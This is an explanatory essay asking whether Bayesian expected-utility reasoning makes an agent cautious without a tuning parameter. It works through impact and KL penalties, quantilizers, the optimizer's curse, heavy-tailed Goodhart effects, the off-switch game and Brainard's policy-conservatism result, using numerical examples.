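# Does Bayesian decision theory make an agent cautious without a tuning parameter?

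## The claim and the terms it rests on

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a piece of software, assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest average value across the hypotheses. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) traces these ideas from Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximize the average value of the outcome, to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth replaced money with an internal quantity he called utility. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximized expected utility.

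Designers of AI agents want an agent to be careful when it knows little, but most of their methods for making it careful depend on a number that somebody has to pick. Some researchers have suggested that a properly Bayesian agent would be careful to the right degree without such a number, because its uncertainty already counts against actions it does not understand.

### One choice and four ways to be careful about it

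Suppose a software agent maintains a company's database. It can run a repair script that it has run hundreds of times and that is reliably worth 10 units, or it can run a new one. Its best guess is that the new script is worth 14 units, but it has hardly any data on that script, and a faulty script could damage records.

An agent that follows its best guess picks an action with an estimated value of 14 over one with an estimated value of 10. Conservatism means choosing a safer or more familiar action over one with a higher point estimate (the single best guess), because the estimate may be wrong. Four families of methods produce conservatism, and each has a tuning parameter, a number that the designer sets, that the data do not determine, and that changes how cautious the agent is.

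- An impact penalty subtracts an amount that grows with how much an action changes the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the change as the shift, compared with doing nothing, in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and multiplied it by a weight λ. If the new script causes 8 units of such change and the old one none, the agent compares 14 − 8λ with 10, and it keeps to the old script whenever λ is above 0.5.
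- A KL penalty charges the agent for departing from a base policy, such as a record of what human operators do. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The number is the strength of the charge, β. Suppose the operators run the new script 1 per cent of the time. The best policy under the penalty multiplies those odds by e^(4/β), where 4 is the gap between the two estimates. The agent then runs the new script about 7 per cent of the time at β = 2, 36 per cent at β = 1 and 97 per cent at β = 0.5.
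- A quantilizer sorts the base policy's choices by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from what it kept. With q = 0.1 and the same operators, the new script fills one of the ten percentage points that survive, so the agent runs it a tenth of the time. With q = 0.01 it runs nothing else.
- A pessimistic bound replaces the best guess with a deliberately low one. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, trains several value estimators and uses their mean minus κ times their spread. If the estimates for the new script have a spread of 5, then 14 − 5κ drops below 10 once κ passes 0.8.

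A single setting of this kind has to apply everywhere, so it can be too strict for actions that are well understood and too lax for actions that are not. Suppose the operators avoided a new script because of a licence fee that has since lapsed, and thousands of runs elsewhere have shown what the script does. The KL penalty and the quantilizer still hold the agent back as much as before, because they measure how unusual an action is, not how well anyone understands it. Now suppose the operators' favourite script is to be run on a kind of database where nobody has tried it. The script is as usual as ever, so neither method discourages the agent from running it.

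This problem comes up often in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try things out. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* that a weak penalty leaves the agent with inflated values for actions the log barely covers, while a strong one pushes it towards copying the log. They also say that the best setting differs between tasks and changes during training. Upadhyay similarly criticises IQL, a popular method, for using one fixed setting in all states, which gives up value where the data are dense and may still overestimate it where they are sparse.

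Turner and colleagues found that, in small grid-like test worlds, side effects began to return when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. They suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful. This is sensible, but it means a human has to search for the value.

A pessimistic bound avoids part of this, since the deduction grows with the spread. But the rate at which spread converts into lost value stays fixed, and that rate can outweigh everything else. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The log contains only pulls of one lever, which pays out half the time. The learned models disagreed about ten times as much over the other lever,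 and a large enough penalty on disagreement made the agent pull the known lever forever, however well the other one would have paid.

Turner and colleagues also remark that one can loosely read λ as the designer's beliefs about how badly the stated reward might be wrong. If λ stands in for a belief, the designer could instead write that belief as a probability and let the agent reason with it.

### From a prior to a decision

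In the database example, the agent considers two hypotheses about the new script. Either it is sound and worth 14, or it is faulty and worth −16 because the damaged records must be restored. For simplicity, the agent's utility equals the payoff.

The prior is the set of probabilities that the agent gives its hypotheses before seeing data; say it is 50 per cent for each. The evidence comes from trial runs on a copy of the database. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis: a sound script passes a trial 90 per cent of the time, and a faulty one passes 30 per cent of the time. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to one. After one passed trial,

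P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Expected utility is the average of an action's utility over outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities. For the new script it is now 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × (−16) = 6.5. The old script is worth 10, so the agent stays with it, even though the likeliest hypothesis by a wide margin puts the new script at 14. That is conservatism by the definition above, and no penalty term produced it. Further passes change the answer, if the trials are independent given the script's true condition:

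| Trials passed | Probability that the script is sound | Expected utility of the new script | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | old script |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.5 | old script |
| 2 | 0.90 | 11.0 | new script |
| 3 | 0.96 | 12.9 | new script |

An agent that kept only its most likely hypothesis would have switched after one trial. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this shortcut the plug-in estimate. It discards epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce), so the chosen action may perform worse in practice than the decision maker expected. Averaging over the posterior accounts for that uncertainty, but the notes describe the average as a reliable guide to performance on the condition that the assumed family of models and the prior are valid.

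### The claim and who has made it

In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent with a correct posterior that maximizes expected utility needs no caution setting. Uncertainty about a possible disaster already lowers an action's expected utility by exactly the right amount, so an added penalty would count that uncertainty twice. The reduction shrinks as evidence accumulates about each situation, without anyone adjusting λ, β, q or κ.

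The claim allows a Bayesian agent to be less cautious than an agent with a penalty. In the bandit of Ni and colleagues, the agent with the penalty set to zero briefly tries the unlogged lever and then commits to whichever lever is better. It loses a little when the unlogged lever turns out worse and gains a lot when it turns out better. Economists call such an agent ambiguity-neutral because it averages over uncertain models without giving extra weight to the bad ones. On this view, an agent that never tries the unlogged lever is making a mistake caused by the penalty.

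Russell is the best-known advocate of something close to this claim. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) rests on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He argues that this uncertainty makes the machine cautious: it will defer to human control, have no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, and tend towards "minimally invasive" help, leaving alone features of the world whose value it does not know. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) presented his thesis to a wide readership as the view that uncertainty about our preferences, together with the need to look to us for guidance, will keep AI systems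 safe.

Russell's statements are more guarded than that summary. The result that such a machine has non-negative value to humans depends on assumptions about which preferences its prior allows for and how that prior is biased. He also concedes that a machine that can never resolve its uncertainty about the objective is equivalent to an ordinary machine with one fixed, average objective. A forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, similarly argues that an agent that expects no future observation to change its mind just maximizes the mixture of the utility functions it considers plausible, however uncertain it is among them. So the caution Russell describes depends on the machine expecting to learn about the objective.

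Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, made the case more directly in a 2018 post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes for it, and many proposals for protecting AI agents from it abandon expected utility. Armstrong thinks that expected utility works fine so long as designers account for all their uncertainty and all their knowledge. (He later defended averaging against worst-case rules too.)

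Armstrong's example has 1,005 variables and an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising them, at diminishing returns. Humans care about five variables that the agent can identify and 100 of the remaining 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Armstrong tries three utility functions.

1. The average of the five known variables. The agent spends 200 on each and ignores the rest, which is the Goodhart failure.
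2. The average of all 105 variables that matter. The agent now spends something on the unknown ones, though less, since each has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. It spends next to nothing on a group of "stiff" variables that cost 40 times as much to raise.
3. The minimum of the 105. The agent raises the five known variables and the ordinary unknown ones to the same level. It gambles on neglecting the stiff variables while there are few of them. By the time there are 40, the chance that at least one matters is about 99 per cent, and the agent raises everything.

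The third agent is the one Armstrong likes, and its caution tracks its uncertainty, as the change in its treatment of the stiff variables shows. But the second agent has the same beliefs. The two behave differently because Armstrong rewrote the utility function, having judged that human value is fragile and that losing any one part of it would be very bad. A soft-min, a smoothed version of the minimum, would also work and would allow less conservative trade-offs, he adds, but somebody would have to decide how soft to make it.

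Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) apply the proposal to present-day software in *Position*, arguing that a Bayesian controller should coordinate systems of several language models. In one of their examples, the controller tracks the probability that a piece of code passes all its tests, treats each model's message as evidence, and requests another opinion only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The database agent uses the same reasoning on a smaller scale. The controller still has parameters, including a confidence threshold or a cost scale that users can set. It also raises each likelihood to a power that reflects how much the source is trusted, and designers can tune that power on held-out tasks. With a power of one half, the agent in the database example would need four passed trials instead of two.

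### Two questions inside one claim

The claim has two parts that are worth assessing separately. The first is that an agent's caution rises and falls with its uncertainty, and the second is that the level of caution is set without a number chosen by the designer. Someone who establishes the first can easily assume the second without showing it.

The database agent shows why that is a mistake. Its caution plainly varied with its uncertainty, and it relaxed as trials came in. But the point at which it relaxed depended on inputs that the trials did not supply:

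| Prior probability that the script is sound | Utility if the script is faulty | Passed trials needed before switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −16 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −16 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −46 | 3 |

A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that people can check and argue over the prior and the utilities in a way that they cannot with a bare λ. The company may have records of how often new scripts turn out faulty, and −16 is supposed to be a repair bill. Papamarkou and colleagues would start their priors from historical frequencies where those exist. For routine decisions with good records, this advantage may be most of what anyone wanted, but it shrinks as the records run out. When the hypotheses concern what humans want, even the likelihood is open to dispute. A commenter on the forum post about information gain objects that the probability of an observation given a utility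 function is arbitrary and not a fact about the world, so nobody can make sure of getting it right.

The two questions have different answers in several existing designs. Luo and colleagues replace the single penalty weight with one that a neural network adjusts for each state, and Upadhyay does something similar with a measure of disagreement between estimators. In both, caution varies with the state, but a person still sets the range within which it varies. Upadhyay also picks κ separately for each task.

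*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a fully Bayesian agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a terrible reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes averse to anything novel, because a novel scheme might lead to −L and there is little left to gain. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to a fixed threshold. Its avoidance of novelty comes entirely from its beliefs and changes with them. But the designers chose L, which affects how much risk the agent accepts. An agent that earns 0.9 from its usual routine and could get 1 from a new scheme will refuse the scheme once the chance of disaster passes 1 per cent if L is 9, or 0.1 per cent if L is 99.

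## What averaging over a posterior discounts and what it ignores

The database agent held back from the new script because it averaged over the chance that the script was faulty. This kind of averaging also corrects the overestimate that tends to arise when an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, and it does so without a separate caution setting. But the correction changes only the estimates, and in many decisions the remaining uncertainty has no effect on what the agent does.

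### Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the mistake in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision maker who has several options and a rough estimate of each one's true value, meaning the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would reveal. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that the errors for any given option average out to zero. The chosen option still turns out worse than its estimate on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its value is overestimated.

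*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment grows as the agent considers more options, reaching 1.54 with ten and, by the same calculation, about 3.2 with a thousand.

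Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. Call the chosen option c and the option that is truly best b. Then

estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as valuable as c, and the second because c had the highest estimate. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero, and the first must therefore average zero or more.

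The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more, because the best one then tends to be chosen. Smith and Winkler set the three true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ and varied Δ. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but they corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. The correction also raised the figure at Δ = 2 from 0.05 to 0.21. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the options move apart than the 2006 paper suggested, and some teaching material still uses the old numbers.

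Errors do less harm when the options share them. If two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, independent errors give a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high. The higher estimate is therefore too high on average. When the errors always go the same way, the chance is 50 per cent and this bias disappears. An over-optimistic assumption that inflates every estimate equally does not favour any option.

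### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler propose a remedy they call "disciplined skepticism", which treats an estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision maker puts a prior on the true values, works out how likely each estimate is given each true value, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on AI safety questions, explains why this removes the curse. The agent chooses using only the estimates, so once they are fixed, the choice is fixed too. Knowing that an option came top therefore adds no information that the posterior has not already used. The posterior mean of the chosen option is its average true value across all the situations that would produce those estimates. Single choices can still go badly, but the agent is not disappointed on average. This holds only if the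 prior and the assumed errors match how true values and errors actually arise.

When everything is normally distributed, the correction has a simple form. Let the true value v have a prior with mean m and variance t², and let the estimate x be v plus noise with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−(v − m)²/(2t²) − (x − v)²/(2s²).

This is a quadratic in v, so the posterior is another bell curve, with its mean at the peak. At the peak the derivative is zero, which gives (m − v)/t² + (x − v)/s² = 0, and rearranging for v gives

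posterior mean = m + (x − m) · t²/(t² + s²).

The agent keeps a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage, and it is stronger when the evidence is noisier. Take a prior with mean 0 and SD 1, and two options:

| Option | Estimate | SD of the noise | Fraction kept | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
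| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

B has the higher estimate, but A has the higher posterior mean, so the agent prefers A, the option it understands better, even though nobody set a penalty. B would need an estimate above 8 for its posterior mean to exceed A's. A pessimistic bound that used the noise SD as its spread would also favor A, but only with κ above two thirds.

The agent still needs values for the variances t² and s², and with a much wider prior, B would rank first again. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy on this ground, asking where the decision maker is to get the distributions. When there are many comparable options, the data can largely supply them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one that Gelman co-wrote a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis,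 which treats the options as draws from a population and estimates the population's mean and spread from the data. Suppose a company has tested several hundred scripts, each with a noise SD of 2, and the estimates vary with an SD of 2.24. The estimates have a variance of about 5, of which noise accounts for 4, so the true values have a variance of about 1. This gives t without anyone choosing it. The company can't estimate t this way for a script unlike any it has tested.

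Shrinkage does not always change the choice. Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results*, considers trials of several interventions where true quality and noise each have an SD of 1. An intervention that scores 4 in its trial has an expected quality of 2, because half of a high score is typically luck. But every score is halved, so the intervention with the highest score is still the best choice. Shrinkage can change the choice when the noise differs between options, as with A and B, or when there is a well-understood alternative. For example, an agent that takes the score of 4 at face value would switch from a familiar intervention known to be worth 2.5, but shrinking the score to 2 would keep it from switching.

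Shrinkage also differs from pessimism in that it can raise an estimate. Suppose an agent has only two options, one with an estimate of −2 and a noise SD of 0.5, the other with an estimate of −3 and a noise SD of 2. With the same prior as before, the posterior means are −1.6 and −0.6, so the agent picks the second option, which it knows less about. A pessimistic bound would push that option further down. Both responses are defensible, but only the pessimistic one is conservative. When all its familiar options look poor, a Bayesian agent will tend to choose unfamiliar ones, because the prior mean is better than anything it has good evidence about.

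### When a very high estimate is a bad sign

Under the normal formula, a higher estimate always raises the agent's expectation. Even if the agent keeps only a fifth of each estimate, a fifth of 100 is more than a fifth of 10. This depends on the errors being normal, which makes very large errors almost impossible. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives an example where this fails. An online experiment that shows an improvement of 2 per cent, give or take 1, is persuasive, but one that shows 50 per cent, give or take 1, was probably set up wrongly. The sampling noise is normal, but setup mistakes have much fatter tails than real improvements do (a distribution has fat or heavy tails if extreme values are relatively common). Cunningham traces the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

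A small extension of option A reproduces the effect. The prior still has mean 0 and SD 1. A measurement is sound 95 per cent of the time, with a noise SD of 0.5, and faulty the other 5 per cent, with a noise SD of 20. The agent cannot see which kind it has, so it has to infer this from the estimate.

| Estimate | Probability that the measurement is sound | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
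| 3 | 0.90 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The possible fault makes almost no difference at an estimate of 2. At 5, a fault is by far the most likely explanation, and the posterior mean falls nearly back to the prior mean of 0. An agent choosing one of these four options would take the one with an estimate of 3, even though two others have higher estimates.

A result called Tweedie's formula, which Cunningham also uses, explains why the shape of the tail matters so much. Let the prior be normal with mean 0 and variance t², let the error be independent of the true value, and let f(x) be the overall probability density of seeing an estimate x. Then

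posterior mean = −t² × (slope of log f at x).

With normal errors, log f is a parabola that keeps getting steeper, so the posterior mean keeps rising, and the formula reduces to the one for options A and B. If large errors become rarer at a steady exponential rate, log f eventually becomes a straight line and the posterior mean levels off. For an error density proportional to e^(−|error|/k), it levels off at t²/k. With heavier tails, such as a power law, log f flattens out and the posterior mean falls back toward 0.

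The AI Safety Camp team found the same pattern numerically. They drew true values and errors from a family of bell-like distributions, all with an SD of 1, whose shape parameter sets how heavy the tails are (2 is the normal distribution, 1 is the exponential case, and lower numbers mean heavier tails). The posterior mean grew without limit unless the errors had both heavier tails than the true values and a shape parameter of 1 or less.

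Another of their examples comes closer to what an agent might face. Options A and B came with known noise levels, but here each action has its own noise level, drawn at random from an exponential distribution, and the agent sees only the estimate. A very high estimate is then mainly a sign that this action's noise level was high. The team found that modest estimates had the highest posterior means, and that the posterior mean decayed to 0 for very high ones, both for true values spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and for normally distributed ones. (The report's text describes noise levels that average about 3.3, while its sampling code produces noise levels that average 0.3. This affects where the curve turns but not the fact that it turns.)

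In a constructed example called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, with heavy tails around each. The posterior mean rises and falls several times as the estimate grows, so an agent that prefers higher estimates can go wrong even in the middle of the range.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study an agent that selects for high estimates without making this correction. They write the estimate as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and look at the average of V among options whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Their appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), proves two results about what happens as the threshold rises.

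- If X has tails heavier than any exponential (the technical condition is that X is "subexponential") and the tails of V are lighter by more than a linear factor, the average of V falls back to what it would be with no selection at all.
- If the tails of X are lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

If V and X are both normal, a very large V + X usually means that both are fairly large, because the probability of a normal variable falls quickly in the tail. Of the outcomes at least 4 SDs above the mean, fewer than 1 per cent reach 5 SDs. With heavy tails, one enormous part is likelier than two large ones, and if the error has the heavier tail, the enormous part is nearly always the error.

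A commenter on the post objects to Thomas and Kwa calling the first result catastrophic, since the selected option is no worse than one picked at random. Thomas and Kwa reply that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model loses an old skill entirely. The objection is fair for the model in their post, because selection can never do worse than chance when errors are independent.

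Heavy tails are much less of a problem for an agent with a correct posterior. It knows that extreme estimates are mostly error, so it chooses an option with a moderate estimate instead. Tuned penalties can fail here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training with a learned reward and a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from a base policy, and finds that the penalty does not solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. The Bayesian correction has an advantage here besides not needing β, because its discount changes with the shape of the error.

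But the agent has to know that shape, and the part that matters is the far tail, where data are scarcest. In the table of possibly broken measurements, the discount came almost entirely from the 5 per cent chance of a fault and the noise SD of 20, yet a designer who had seen fifty sound measurements and no broken ones might have left the fault out of the model. The agent would then value the option with an estimate of 5 at 4. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning fully solves this form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*.

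It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post gives an example in which the true value is normal with an SD of 1. The estimate has normal noise with a variance of 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and no noise otherwise, so it is unbiased for every true value and its errors are light-tailed. If noise of the same size were independent of the true value, selecting for higher and higher estimates would raise the average true value without limit. In the example, very high estimates come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the average true value approaches only 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but the highest estimates favour the top of the noisy range.) Selection is therefore far less useful than with independent noise, even though the estimates of the best options are more accurate.

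An estimate can also go wrong without any noise. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a measure that leaves out something people care about. In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, a limited budget has to cover both, and the agent maximizes happiness alone. It starts with 3 units of each and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, when 6.6 was possible. Shrinking the happiness figure would not help, because the figure is accurate. The agent would need to put some probability on the hypothesis that beauty matters.

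### What the average leaves out

The posterior mean adjusts for the noise in an estimate but not for the uncertainty that remains afterward. If utility equals value, an option's expected utility is its posterior mean, however wide the spread around it.

Option A has an estimate of 2 and a noise SD of 0.5, while option C has an estimate of 8.1 and a noise SD of 2. The posterior mean is 1.6 for A and 1.62 for C, and the posterior SD is 0.45 for A and 0.89 for C. The chance that the true value is below zero is about 1 in 5,800 for A and about 1 in 29 for C. An agent whose utility is linear in value still picks C, giving up the far safer option for an expected gain of 0.02.

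By definition, uncertainty about an option changes its value to a Bayesian agent only by moving the mean. This holds in three well-known settings.

**Uncertainty about the reward.** Researchers often model a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. Russell's concession that a machine which can never resolve its uncertainty acts on one average objective follows from a standard result about such tasks, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, recall. If the agent gives probability pᵢ to reward function Rᵢ, the expected total reward of a course of action is

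Σᵢ pᵢ (Σₜ Rᵢ at step t) = Σₜ (Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ at step t),

and the right-hand side is just the total reward under the average function. The two sides are equal because addition can be done in any order.

Suppose the database agent can delete an old archive to free up space worth 1 unit. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the archive is worthless and a 10 per cent chance that the company would value it at 8. Deleting is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, so the agent deletes it, as would an agent that was certain the archive was worth 0.8. If the 8 were 12, the archive's average value would be 1.2, and the agent would keep it, as would an agent certain of that value. The agent weights a possible loss by its probability but adds no further penalty for being uncertain.

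Suppose the agent could also ask first, and the person would answer yes or no by tossing a coin. Asking is worth 0.1, half of what deleting is worth, so the agent does not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent never gains by leaving the use of an off switch to a human whose decision is unrelated to whether the action is good, though it can gain when that decision carries information.

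The averaging result applies to uncertainty about rewards but not to uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose a plan needs two steps to succeed, and each succeeds with the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The plan's chance of success is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41 per cent, whereas using the average probability of 0.5 for each step would give 25 per cent. Here the agent's uncertainty makes the plan more attractive.

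In the 1950s the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed that, for a large class of control problems, the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if the unknown quantities equaled their expected values. This result, called certainty equivalence, holds when the system responds linearly to the controller's actions, the costs are squared deviations from a target, and random disturbances add to the state.

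A heating controller shows why. The room is d degrees above its target, the controller changes the temperature by u degrees, and the cost is (d + u)² for the discomfort plus u² for the effort. If the controller's belief about d has mean 4 and variance σ², the expected cost is

(4 + u)² + σ² + u².

The uncertainty adds σ² to the expected cost whatever the controller does, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. The best action is u = −2 whether σ is 0.1 degrees or 5 degrees. Because the cost is squared, a better thermometer would lower the expected cost. But no setting of u reduces the uncertainty, so acting more gently wouldn't help.

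This changes when the controller does not know how strongly the room responds to it. Suppose a planned change of u degrees produces b·u degrees, where b has mean 1 and SD 1. The expected cost then includes an extra term u², because a larger change makes the resulting temperature more uncertain. The best action shrinks from −2 to about −1.3. So averaging can make the controller act more gently without an added penalty, but only where its action creates the uncertainty.

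**A single bet.** Imagine a gambler who may stake any fraction of their wealth at even odds, so that a winning stake doubles and a losing one disappears. The gambler's utility is the logarithm of wealth, which makes losses hurt more than equal gains please. With a probability p of winning and a stake of f, the expected utility, apart from a constant, is

p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, the gambler stakes 20 per cent of their wealth.

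Suppose the gambler does not know p and thinks it equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The right stake is nothing if p is 0.4 and 60 per cent if it is 0.8. Expected utility is linear in p, so averaging it over the two cases replaces p with its mean, 0.6, and the best stake is again 20 per cent. The same is true if p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Uncertainty about p does not change the best stake as long as the mean stays the same.

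The gambler in this example is cautious, whereas someone with linear utility would stake everything. The caution comes from the logarithmic utility and depends on the risk of losing, not on how well the gambler understands that risk. The same is true if the bet is repeated, provided that the gambler sees every result whatever they stake. They should update p after each round and stake 2p − 1 on the next.

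Gamblers who use this rule often stake only half of what it recommends, because they distrust their estimate of p. A wide posterior does not justify halving the stake, but shrinking the estimate towards the prior mean can. Suppose the estimate of 0.6 comes from 6 wins in 10 rounds, and the gambler's prior is equivalent to 5 wins in 10 earlier rounds. The posterior mean is then 11/20, or 0.55, and the best stake is 10 per cent.

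## How the shape of the utility function sets the amount of caution

The gambler's caution came from logarithmic utility. In general, much of a Bayesian agent's caution comes from the curvature of its utility function, meaning how far the function bends away from a straight line. Someone has to choose that curvature. Defenders of the claim that no tuning parameter is needed can say that choosing it is just writing down what people want. That is convincing in some cases, but in others the curvature is a tuning parameter.

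### Brainard's case for caution without a coefficient

The most encouraging result for the claim comes from economics. The American economist William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how a government should act when it does not know how strongly its policy will work. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a compact version of the problem. A policymaker wants to move some outcome, such as economic growth, by an amount y. An action of size x moves it by b·x, where b is uncertain and has mean B and variance v. The loss is the squared distance between b·x and y, so the average loss is

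(y − B·x)² + v·x².

The first term is the square of the miss that the policymaker expects. The second is the unpredictability that the action itself creates, which grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2B(y − B·x) + 2v·x = 0, and therefore

x = B·y / (B² + v).

With B = 1 and y = 10, the best action is 10 when v is 0, 8 when v is 0.25, 5 when v is 1 and 2 when v is 4. The policymaker accepts falling short of the target on average to make the result less variable. This is conservatism in the sense defined earlier, since a policymaker who treated the best guess of b as certain would choose 10. If new data cut the variance from 1 to 0.25, the best action would rise from 5 to 8 without anyone adjusting anything.

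No one set a caution coefficient here, and multiplying the loss by any constant leaves x unchanged. The same effect made the heating controller act more gently when the strength of the room's response was uncertain. The economist Alan Blinder later called the idea the "Brainard Conservatism Principle", and Barlevy reports that it has drawn considerable attention from policymakers and researchers.

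### The same beliefs under four losses

But as Barlevy points out, Brainard assumed a quadratic loss. A simple example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose b is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the target is 10. The mean of b is 1, so an agent that treated 1 as the true value would choose x = 10.

| Loss | Best action | Outcome if b = 0.5 | Outcome if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
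| Absolute distance from the target | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Squared distance | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth power of the distance | 9.17 | 4.58 | 13.75 |
| Largest possible distance (worst-case rule) | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The agent's beliefs are the same in every row, yet its caution ranges from a one-third reduction to none at all.

In this problem, an agent that weighs large misses more heavily takes a larger action, because a small action leads to the largest miss. At x = 6.67, the agent hits the target exactly if b is 1.5 but falls 6.67 short if b is 0.5. This is still the best choice under absolute loss, because one more unit of action would reduce the miss by 0.5 in the weak case (b = 0.5) and add 1.5 in the strong case (b = 1.5). The worst-case rule increases the action until the two misses are equal. Its answer depends only on the ends of the range, as Barlevy shows, and here they lie symmetrically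 around 1.

A loss function can also weight errors in the two directions differently. If the squared loss for falling short is three times the loss for overshooting by the same distance, the best action is 10, and the caution disappears. If the loss for overshooting is three times as large instead, the best action is about 7.1.

Brainard's squared loss is a good approximation for small misses, even for people with different tastes, because almost any smooth loss that is smallest at the target looks like a parabola close to it. The fourth power is an exception because it is unusually flat at the target. When outcomes stay near the target, the formula for x therefore requires almost no choice of loss function. The approximation is worst for large misses, which are the ones where people most want an agent to be careful.

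### When uncertainty calls for more action

Even with the squared loss fixed, uncertainty doesn't always reduce the action. Suppose a random disturbance u, with mean zero, also moves the outcome, and that u tends to be low when b is high. If c is the covariance between b and u, the best action becomes

x = (B·y − c) / (B² + v).

With B = 1, v = 0.25 and y = 10, a covariance of −3 gives x = 10.4, which is more than the 10 the agent would choose if it knew b was 1. The action is now partly a hedge, because it has its strongest effect when the disturbance is pushing the outcome down, so a larger action makes the outcome less variable.

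Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can have a similar effect. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) found that when a central bank does not know how persistent inflation is, it may do best to respond to shocks more aggressively, because doing so reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters in his model made the best response weaker, as in Brainard's problem.

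A two-period example shows how this works. Inflation is 4 points above target. Raising interest rates removes x points at once and costs x² in lost output, and a fraction ρ of the remaining inflation carries over to the next period, where it costs its square. The total is

x² + ρ²·(4 − x)².

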